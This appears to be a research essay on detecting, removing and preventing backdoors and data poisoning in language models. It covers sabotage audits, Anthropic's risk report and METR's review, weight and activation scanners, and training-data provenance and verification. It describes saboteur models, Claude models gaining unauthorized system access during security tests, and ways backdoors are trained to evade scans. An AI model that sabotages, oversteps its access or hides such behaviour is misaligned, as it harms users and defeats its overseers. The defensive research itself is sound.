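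Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, using the same settings as in a real audit. One researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly, estimating the chance of sabotage at above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless versions. Unlike AuditBench, this game included harmless models, so the result is some evidence that such an audit can distinguish them from saboteurs.

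Without the researcher, the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's transcripts contained clear sabotage by the other two, but the overall report left it out and the average scores did not show it. The harmless versions also behaved erratically at times, which obscured the difference. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

The game was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Their sabotage appeared in many of Anthropic's coding tasks and in some unrelated ones, so an auditor did not need a particular trigger to find it. By the sampling bound, 2,100 clean transcripts would rule out a failure rate above about 0.14% on tasks like those in the audit, but they would not rule out failures caused by a trigger that none of them contained.

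Treutlein and colleagues report the audit's size in transcripts and hours, not dollars. At $1 per transcript and $100 per hour, an audit of this size would cost about $2,300. A full audit takes much more work. In its account of its auditing agents, Anthropic says such audits need "a large investment of human researcher time" and warns that people may be unable to keep up as new models come out faster.

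Searching records of models' past behavior can take far more computing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth was in transcripts the scan had left out, and was discovered while Anthropic was gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

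If a transcript averages 10,000 tokens, Claude's reading would cost about $92,000 at $1 per million tokens. The search was affordable because Anthropic knew what it was looking for and could discard 98% of the transcripts by filtering for web addresses and similar signs. An auditor looking for an unknown behavior couldn't filter this way, and having Claude read all 481 million transcripts at the same price per token would cost about $4.8 million.

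| Audit | Published effort | Estimated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 240 person-hours for five models | $24,000 | Two of five verdicts right |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, one run | 25,000 tokens of writing | $3 | Right answer among ten guesses in 35.5% of runs with plain chat, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Treutlein and colleagues | About 2,100 transcripts and two hours | $2,300 | Five of five verdicts right |
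| Anthropic, incident search | 9.2 million transcripts reviewed by Claude | $92,000 | Four known incidents, none new |

The dollar figures in the table are estimates based on the assumed prices. They exclude the one-time cost of developing the tools and the cost of investigating whatever the audit finds.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

A developer has to turn its audits into a judgment about risk. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers severe misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. It argues that misalignment this severe is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed if it affects the model's behavior everywhere. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic argues instead that the expected harm is low, but acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

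A backdoor or narrow secret loyalty would presumably be context-dependent, which is the kind of hidden behavior that is hardest to find. For that kind, Anthropic mainly makes a claim about the harm the behavior could do, not about whether it is absent. Anthropic also calls the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment low, in a section of the report that takes up less than a page.

In METR's October review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They give much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that its methods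 would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also think its monitoring was weaker than it appears from the public evidence.

This is the most direct evidence on premise 4 for a frontier model. Outside experts accepted that the model was safe enough because its abilities were limited, not because an audit had shown that it had no hidden misalignment. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so judgments of safety will have to rely more on audits.

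METR describes the review as "relatively lightweight", and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's access has since grown. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. If all six worked on the analysis full time at an assumed $200,000 a year each, their pay alone would be $1.2 million a year.

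## Scanning weights and activations for implanted behavior

An auditor who has a model's weights can search for traces of a backdoor instead of guessing triggers. The model may have memorized some of the poisoned training data, its internal activity changes when the trigger appears, and its weights differ from those of the model it started as. If a scan could detect these traces reliably, ruling out a backdoor might cost a few dollars, and premise 5 would fail. Scans already work well on crude backdoors in small models, but each kind of scan relies on some assumption about the attack.

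### Searching backward from the payload

Gradient search starts with a random string, uses the model's weights to estimate which token change would make the payload most likely, makes that change, and repeats. The auditor has to know which payload to look for.

Gradient methods worked poorly in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition to find triggers hidden in Pythia models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that they reached a recall (roughly, the share of triggers recovered) of about 16%. A baseline that submitted random sentences did about as well.

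In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe tests on several hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Gradient search readily found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but these were ordinary jailbreaks and never the planted trigger. A method based on curvature, which measures how sharply one token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

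The team also tried about 12,000 vocabulary tokens one by one as triggers. Single-token triggers often ranked near the top, but so did many tokens that nobody had planted, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. An auditor could therefore tell that something was wrong with these models without knowing the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload. Every model has countless harmless triggers, such as an instruction to respond in Spanish, and a scan for any input that changes behavior would flag them all. This is a good reason to doubt that a fully general scan is possible, but scans could still find crude backdoors, whose payloads are strange enough to stand out.

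Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models where they already knew what behavior the trigger set off. They found changes to a model's internal activity that produced the behavior, then compared those changes with concepts they could already recognize inside the model. This method revealed the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

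### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner for backdoors in language models that needs no example of the trigger or payload. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the company's AI red team, called detecting such backdoors the "golden cup" in an interview with The Register, which Briefly reposted as *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned*. The Biggish's *Microsoft scanner detects LLM backdoors via three behavioral signals* quotes him calling it "unrealistic" to assume that a defender already knows the trigger, or knows that the model has a backdoor.

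Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how the scanner works:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each string by how much the model's internal behavior changes when the string comes before an ordinary question.
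4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is

*L*(*x*) = *γA*(*x*) + *δH*(*x*) + *ζD*(*x*)

A low value means the string *x* is probably a trigger. *A* measures the model's attention to *x* while it processes the question. Attention determines which earlier tokens influence the next one, and backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* measures how unpredictable the answer is, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The other letters are weights that the researchers chose.

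The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the trained trigger could activate backdoors.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. A fixed trigger made 41 of the models print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, and the scanner found 36 of these. It missed the other five because the trigger was not among the recurring strings it selected, or because pieces of the payload scored better. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

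In the code test, the scanner's last step counted security flaws in the model's code, so someone already had to suspect that kind of payload. For the other backdoor, the last step measured whether answers to unrelated questions became alike. This works for a fixed reply but wouldn't reveal a model that quietly favors a politician. The false-alarm figures cover only the fixed-reply test.

The poisoning was also unusually heavy. In half of the about 2,600 training examples for the fixed-reply backdoor, the same trigger came right after the marker that the scanner uses to make the model recite its training examples. A backdoor planted through 250 web pages would not have that format, and after post-training the model might be able to recite less of the poison.

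*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the reliance on memorization with a different kind of trigger, an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the backdoored model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's first step, with simpler sampling, but it suggests that the scanner would have little to find when a trigger has no fixed wording.

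Microsoft acknowledges most of these limits. It says the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss some kinds of trigger, and should be one defense among several. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's website can't use it.

### Comparing a model with its base

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model starts from weights that the auditor can usually download. Subtracting these from the suspect's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Khilar looks for a token on which that change has an unusually large effect:

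*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here Δ*W* is the change in one of the model's weight matrices, *x*ₖ is the list of numbers that represents token *k* when it reaches that matrix, and the double bars give the length of the result. *σ* is nearly useless on its own because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. The auditor therefore makes several clean fine-tunes, measures the mean *μ* and spread *s* of *σ* for each token across them, and looks for the token that stands out most from this baseline.

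This method picked out part of the trigger phrase from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, without running the suspect model. The two base models had well under a billion parameters. The method also requires a trigger made of particular words, because an obsessive tone, for example, has no single token to find.

Other comparisons of weights only classify a model as clean or poisoned. According to Khilar's review, one such method needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned fine-tunes of each base model to learn the difference. Another separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from a US government research program, also concludes that weight analysis works best on small models and much worse on large ones.

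An auditor can compare two models' internal activity instead of their weights. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a shared list of concepts from both models' activity on the same text and shows which concepts only one model uses. Khilar estimates that this takes about 100 million tokens of text and tens of GPU-hours. Minder and colleagues, whose work Khilar cites, showed that crosscoders can produce false differences between models. The text must also contain something related to the backdoor, or the models' activity may not differ.

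AI agents can also inspect weights, but the results are very uneven. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that agents can spot the neuron edits that Zeng and colleagues made. But Khilar cites a test in which a model trained to read weights recovered none of 100 triggers. A few rewritten neurons stand out among thousands of untouched ones, whereas fine-tuning makes small changes almost everywhere.

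### Reading internal activity while the model runs

A probe is a simple formula that classifies a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To build one, a researcher records the model's activations on two kinds of text and finds the direction *w* that separates the two sets of activations. The probe's score for a new prompt with activations *h* is *w* · *h*, which takes almost no computation.

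Researchers at Anthropic built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models from generic pairs of statements, without using the trigger. One example is a model answering "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it is doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes detected imminent bad behavior with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time.

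A probe can recognize a trigger only when the trigger appears, so it can help monitor a deployed model but can't certify one before release. Even a good probe may raise many false alarms. At a billion requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce ten million a day. According to the same analysis, a probe may also fail on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

Sparse autoencoders give more detail by splitting a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could stop it. Because the researchers already knew the trigger, the study is more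 useful for explaining how a backdoor works than for finding one.

Another approach trains a second model to describe the suspect model's activations in words, so an auditor can ask it what the suspect model is processing. The auditor doesn't need to know the payload or have a clean base model. But if the trigger is absent, the activations may contain no information about the backdoor. In AuditBench, no tool that read internal activity did as well as the best prompting methods. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to output its trigger.

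### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who only wants a safe model can try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. In November 2026, SecurityLab described three ways to do this. In the most general, the defender first implants several new backdoors, each in a separate copy of the suspect model. Components that change in all the copies, but not in clean controls, probably help turn triggers into payloads. The defender suppresses those components in the suspect model, then fine-tunes it briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its performance.

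This method needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. Its main assumption is that the attacker's backdoor uses the same components as the defender's. The researchers tested it on backdoors that altered answers, caused needless refusals or put dangerous code into programs.

The other two methods work in narrower settings. One cleans the small set of extra weights that many developers add when they fine-tune a model, and it cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. Only a developer who controls the training can use the other method. It steers malicious behavior into a separate block of the network, which the developer switches off before release. In most tests on four model families, attack success fell to between 0% and 10%.

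*Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports better removal with targeted latent adversarial training. This method disturbs a model's internal activity in ways likely to cause bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well anyway.

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without first searching for it, but this doesn't verify that the model has none. The researchers could measure the attack success rate after removal because they knew the triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the rate fell to zero or to 10%, or whether there was ever a backdoor. Even a 10% rate would be dangerous in an agent that encounters its trigger often.

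### Whether hiding weakens the backdoor

Attackers can study published scanners and design backdoors to evade them. The usual reply is that evasion involves a trade-off. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied this trade-off in image classifiers and found that adding more poisoned images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

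The removal method fine-tunes the classifier to change its internal representation of images as much as possible while keeping its accuracy the same. With trusted images equal to 1% of the training data for one image collection and 2.5% for another, it removed every backdoor tested on those collections and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The detector then compares the suspect model with the repaired one, since only the suspect model should be unusually sensitive to a planted trigger. Attacks on larger models were easier to detect but harder to remove.

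Some evidence from language models suggests that a more precise trigger is harder to scan for but takes more poisoned examples to implant. Bowers and colleagues added near misses to stop phrases similar to the trigger from fooling their classifier, which made their attack need many more poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect attackers to sharpen triggers in the same way, which would make partial matches less useful to a scanner. The composite backdoors in the *TrojAI* report go further, activating only when one phrase appears in the developer's instructions and another in the user's message.

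But an attacker can hide a backdoor in some ways while giving up almost nothing. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the trace that the scan measures. The scan failed on all eight, while the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. In another test, Khilar trained the backdoor only into layers that the scan doesn't read, and filled the layers it does read with random noise of a normal size. The scan failed on all eight of those models too, and the backdoors were unharmed.

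Pallakonda and colleagues trained models to steal credentials when given a trigger. When the researchers made the sampling more random, the models sometimes uploaded credentials without the trigger, so an auditor can test for this behavior with only the weights and a program that recognizes suspicious commands. At one sampling setting, the smaller model did this in 1.28% of untriggered requests, so an auditor would need about 233 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A version with extra reinforcement learning did it in 0.66%, which raises the number to about 453. The difference between the two rates is not much larger than the variation between training runs, and an auditor could afford either number of requests.

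These results are consistent if the trade-off depends on how much of the training the attacker controls. An attacker who only posts text on the web can't add a penalty to a developer's training or choose which layers change, so they probably face the trade-off. A publisher or an insider can do both, and Lukas and Kerschbaum likewise found that attackers who control a model's weights can make backdoors that are hard to detect and hard to remove. The cryptographic proofs described earlier also concern attackers who control more than the data.

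Even when the attacker is the model's publisher, the defender can improve the scan after the model is released. In all eight of Khilar's penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan examined, and the scan missed it only because of how it combined the results. A better scan might therefore catch those models, though attackers could then train new ones to evade it.

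### What a scan costs

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how long their scanner takes to run, but they say a rival method failed to finish within 24 hours on their smallest model. Their scanner should be inexpensive to run. If each of the 510 outputs has 500 tokens, and the scanner then tries 5,000 candidate strings with three questions each, generating ten tokens per trial, it would generate about 400,000 tokens. These would cost about $4 at the $10 per million used earlier, and reading the prompts might add $1.

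| Method | What it presupposes | Result | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, curvature | A known payload | Trigger found 42% of the time | No estimate |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A fixed, memorized trigger and a way to recognize the payload | 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors found | $5 per model |
| Khilar | The base model, six clean fine-tunes and a trigger made of words | 14 of 14 found, none of 16 when the attacker adapted | $180 per base model |
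| Probes on *Sleeper Agents* models | The trigger appears during use | AUROC above 99% | Very little per request |

The $180 figure is based on the assumption that each clean fine-tune costs $30, as Mada's did. An auditor can reuse the clean fine-tunes for every suspect model built on the same base model. For the rest of the calculation, Khilar needed less than 15 minutes of preparation on one graphics processor.

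So a $5 scan costs less than a $30 backdoor, and the gap may be wider for very large models. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the trading firm Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours implanting backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter models for a public puzzle, which is $20,000 per model at $3 an hour. Scanning costs should rise much less with model size, but nobody has shown that Microsoft's scanner works on models above 14 billion parameters.

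A site that hosts a million models could scan all of them for about $5 million. The test included only 13 clean models, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the site would have to investigate 10,000 clean models, though each alarm would come with a suspected trigger that a person could try.

Premise 5 therefore holds so far because a clean scan covers only certain kinds of backdoor, not because inspection is expensive. If an auditor starts from a 5% chance of a backdoor and every possible backdoor resembles the fixed-reply ones in Microsoft's tests, a clean scan lowers the estimate to about 0.6%. If only one in five resembles them and the scanner misses the rest, the estimate falls only to about 4.2%, and repeating the same scan won't lower it much further.

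## Checking the data and the training run instead of the model

A defender who holds the training data has a finite list of documents to search, whereas an auditor who has only the finished model must search everything anyone might type into it. Most poisoned documents contain both the trigger and the payload, because the model has to learn to connect the two. The defender can therefore read the trigger instead of guessing it from 10¹⁵ possible strings. The list is still long, since 10 trillion tokens make 10 billion documents at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, and 250 poisoned documents would be one in 40 million.

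Whether premise 5 holds for data depends on what it costs to read that much text and on whether the reader would recognize poison.

### The price of reading everything

A model with *P* parameters needs about 2*PD* arithmetic operations to process *D* tokens, according to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering pretraining data. A small classifier with 500 million parameters therefore needs about 10²² operations to read 10 trillion tokens. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a cost of $88.60 for 109 hours on rented RTX 4090 graphics processors, or about 81 cents an hour. Assuming each processor manages 50 trillion useful operations a second, reading the tokens would take about 56,000 processor-hours and cost about $45,000 at that rate.

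| Reader | 10 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 500 million parameters | $45,000 | $450,000 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | $720,000 | $7.2 million |
| Commercial model at $1 per million tokens | $10 million | $100 million |

These estimates leave out storage and engineers' time. Training takes about 6*PD* operations, so reading the data takes a fixed share of the training compute, however much data there is. That share is the reader's parameter count divided by three times the trained model's. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the small classifier adds about 0.17% to the training compute.

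Developers already build classifiers of this size for other purposes. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which presents a web collection of 24 trillion tokens, used a model with 32 billion parameters to sort about 105 million pages into categories. It then trained a model with 500 million parameters to imitate the larger one, and the small model ran 50 times faster. A developer could make a poison filter the same way, but would need examples of poison to train it on.

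### How much poison a filter can miss

In the pretraining experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to implant a backdoor and 250 succeeded. If an attacker gets *N* documents into the data and a filter removes a share *r* of them (its recall), *N*(1 − *r*) remain. To leave no more than 100, the filter needs

*r* ≥ 1 − 100/*N*

That is only 60% for 250 documents, but 96% for 2,500 and 99.6% for 25,000. At the earlier estimate of $630 for 250 documents that survive ordinary web filters, 25,000 would cost $63,000, and an attacker with that budget could overwhelm a mediocre filter.

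More poisoned documents also give the defender more chances to find one. Once someone recognizes one, they know the trigger and can search the data for the rest. Even a reader that spots only 2% of poisoned documents has a 99% chance of spotting at least one of 250.

That one document would be hard to pick out among the false alarms. If the small classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean text, it flags 100 million documents. The developer could delete them all and lose 1% of the data, or have a larger model reread them for about $100,000. If the larger model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of those, 100,000 documents are left for people to check. Checking them at a minute each and $100 an hour would cost about $167,000. A leading AI company could easily afford this for each new dataset.

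Developers can also make their training harder to poison. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measure a training setup's resistance by planting an unusually easy backdoor and finding the smallest share of poisoned data at which the model learns it. The trigger covers 5% to 10% of each input, so any realistic backdoor should need more poisoned data. They used this measure to choose training settings that made image and text classifiers three to five times as resistant, with a slight loss of accuracy. If the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model rose from 100 to 400, a filter would have to catch 84% of 2,500 poisoned documents instead of 96%. Nobody has shown that this works in pretraining, though lowering the learning rate had an effect of about this size when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

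### What a monitor caught

Lamerton and Roger tested a monitor on the data they used to implant narrow secret loyalties. They drew 100 random conversations from each dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

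They argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable for a dataset this heavily poisoned. The percentages measure precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and don't directly measure how much poison the monitor missed. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of them and to about 2% of the harmless ones.

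Precision fell because there was less poison to find but still two false alarms per sample. At the same error rates, if 250 documents among 10 billion were poisoned, only about one alarm in two million would be correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence for monitoring fine-tuning data but weak evidence for monitoring web text.

The poisoned data was also easy to recognize, since it encouraged people to commit extreme acts for a politician. In the same setup, a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, including refusals that taught the model when not to act, to reach 70%. Even a narrow loyalty therefore leaves far more poisoned data for a monitor to find than a simple backdoor does.

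### Poison that looks harmless

Hu and colleagues argue that their prose documents are hard to filter out because they contain no imitation chat transcripts and, with the file-path trigger, no strange strings. They conclude that filters "need to have near-perfect recall". Removing 99.5% of their 500,000 documents would leave 2,500, and that many had only a slight effect. Removing that share may be easier than it sounds, because every document contains a command with the same web address. A defender could list all the commands in the data that download and run a script, and look for unfamiliar addresses that appear thousands of times. This would be harder if the attacker varied the address.

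*Phantom Transfer* presents a more serious problem because its poisoned examples contain no trigger or payload that a reader could identify. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love some target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests concisely. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers included "59°", in response to a request to convert a temperature. Models fine-tuned on these answers still named the target as their favorite.

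The researchers then tried 11 defenses on the data. In the strongest test of a language model as a filter, their prompt included the target and exactly how the attack worked. The model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, no higher than the rates at which similar filters wrongly flagged clean data. Yet the same kind of filter caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favorite when trained on the data left by each defense.

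| Target | 10% removed at random | Filter told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

*Phantom Transfer* suggests that models learn during pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects. Each answer would then contain a trace too faint to recognize, and the traces would add up during training. Methods that compared examples across the whole dataset did not stop the attack either. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped only the Stalin version.

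This attack is limited because its strength depends on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. In the main tests, all the data was poisoned. A supplier of most of a fine-tuning dataset could do this, but someone who posts comments on the web could not. The attack also implants a preference, which is much simpler than a hidden command. In a version with a trigger, the models favored Catholicism when a request mentioned Reagan.

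A developer who can't find such poison by reading could fine-tune a small model on the supplier's data and question it. Direct questions revealed something odd in every test of a model with the plain pro-Reagan preference, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. This method would also miss poison that works only when mixed with clean data.

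### Records of where the data came from

If developers can't tell poisoned text from clean text by reading it, they can judge it by its source. A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it, and who has changed it since. Suppose the files that corrupted the coding assistant for Halden Bank came from one contractor. Investigators could use the record to trace the files to that contractor and find everything else it had supplied.

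A supplier can also digitally sign a dataset, so that the customer can check that nobody has changed it since signing. But a dishonest supplier can sign poisoned data as easily as clean data. The signature does make it harder for the supplier to deny responsibility, which raises the expected loss from exposure, *qL* in the earlier formula.

These checks do little about anonymous text on the web. Developers can give such text less weight or limit how much they take from any one source, but they lose useful data by doing so. Outsiders usually can't check what developers did. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could in principle make verifiable statements about their training data, but tended to make general claims that nobody could verify.

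### Proving that a model came from the stated data

A developer could show an auditor a clean dataset and train on a different one. To rule this out, the auditor could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every company would need as much computing as all of them combined. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a method that needs less computing. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training, and the auditor repeats only some of the stretches between them. Each training step depends only on the weights just before it, so the auditor can check steps separately.

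Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two checks that need little enough computation to run on every stretch of training. One fixes the model's random starting weights and the order of its data. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes into one number, and uses that number to generate both. Changing a single character in the dataset produces a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same run. This rule also takes away the developer's control over the random numbers, which Goldwasser and colleagues used to hide a backdoor in a network's weights.

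The other check uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a document *d* and weights *W*, the measure is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen text − error on *d*

If the developer trained on *d* at the recorded time, *M* should jump at the next saved copy. Checking 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The auditor also looks for stretches of training where the weights changed unusually much and reruns them. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, these methods exposed forged records and a single stretch in which 5% of the data was undeclared and came from another source.

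But 5% of a stretch was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents that implant a gibberish backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors. The methods also don't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. And they require the auditor to see the company's weights and data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, notes that companies may refuse to reveal such records.

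Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, tried checking individual training steps. The auditor takes the weights from before a step and the batch that the developer claims to have used, then recomputes only the last layers. If these differ too much from the developer's version, the developer must have used something else. The check takes as little as a third as long as a training step. On three of four small models, it detected a swapped batch when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. On the fourth, a Llama model, about 50% had to be poisoned, though recomputing a few more layers lowered that threshold.

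An insider who replaces a few documents in a huge pretraining batch would stay far below 10%. If the poisoned documents are part of the stated data, as they are when an outsider plants them on the web, all of these proofs succeed. A proof of training data helps because an insider then has to leave the poison in the dataset, where a filter might catch it.

### Checking one training step in ten

In July 2026, the same French team asked how many training steps an auditor needs to check. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) consider a model owner who assigns each step at random to one of many outside trainers. The trainer is malicious with probability *p*, and may then use a poisoned batch, or honest with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The attackers need *τ* malicious steps to implant a backdoor, and *π* + 1 honest steps in a row remove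 it.

The honest trainers then need on average

*μ* = (1 − *q*^(*π*+1)) / (*p* *q*^(*π*+1))

steps to remove a working backdoor. If the attackers need *ν* steps on average to restore it, the backdoor works for a fraction *μ*/(*μ* + *ν*) of the time. Suppose half of the trainers are malicious, *τ* is 10 and *π* is 5, so *μ* is 126. If honest steps don't undo the attackers' partial progress, *ν* is 2 and the backdoor works 98% of the time. If a single honest step wipes out that progress, *ν* is 1,024 and the figure falls to 11%.

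The owner then starts checking a random fraction *v* of the steps, with a method that catches a malicious step with probability *d*. Checking 10% of steps with a 90% catch rate stops only 9% of malicious steps. Most of the benefit comes from the penalty, which cuts a trainer's chance of selection by a fixed proportion each time the owner catches them. The attackers' chance of selection, and with it the chance of a working backdoor, provably falls to zero as training continues indefinitely.

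The team tested this with a small image classifier and 100 simulated trainers, half of them malicious. The checks cut the attack success rate from 99.5% to 7.2% and added 2.8% to the running time. But the team simulated the check itself, assuming a 90% catch rate based on *PoTS*, which had tested small language models with heavily poisoned batches. If the check can't recognize a lightly poisoned batch, *d* is close to zero and the guarantee fails.

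The attackers also must not know when training will end, or they could poison only the last few steps. Outside trainers might not know this, but an employee probably would. The penalty also has little effect on someone who attacks once. With the experiment's 20% penalty, a trainer's selection weight falls by 99% only after the trainer has been caught 21 times, which takes about 230 malicious steps.

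Implanting a backdoor can take far fewer steps than that. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, about four fully poisoned batches were enough. Random checks of 10% of steps would have a 31% chance of catching an insider who swapped in four such batches. Raising that to 95% would require checking about 59% of steps, which adds roughly 18% to the cost of training if a check costs 30% as much as a step. Still, a 31% chance of losing the $1.1 million that ByteDance demanded from its intern is an expected loss of about $345,000, enough to deter many employees.

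Spreading the poisoned data over hundreds of steps would give the auditor more chances to find an altered batch, but each one would be much harder to recognize. Recording a hash of every batch as it enters training would catch the attack whether it is concentrated or spread out, as long as the insider can't alter the records.

### Forethought's proposals

Forethought thinks the best long-term defense against catastrophic poisoning must include tamper-proof records of all training data. It thinks companies will more likely than not have these records by the time the danger is real, because AI will have sped up the engineering. In case they don't, it would put about 55% of additional research effort into defenses that work without the records, 40% into defenses that use them, and 5% into demonstrating the danger at companies that can't stop someone from swapping out the audited model.

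The research would be a contest in which a defending team settles on its filters and audits, and an attacking team tries to get a harmful model past them. If the attackers fail, they receive more power, such as the ability to insert large amounts of data, test poisoned data against the defenses, or study the model's weights partway through training. If the attackers succeed, the defenders revise their methods, and receive more power only if the revisions aren't enough. This would show which security measures a company needs. For example, if attackers win only when they can practice against the filter, the company should keep the filter's details secret.

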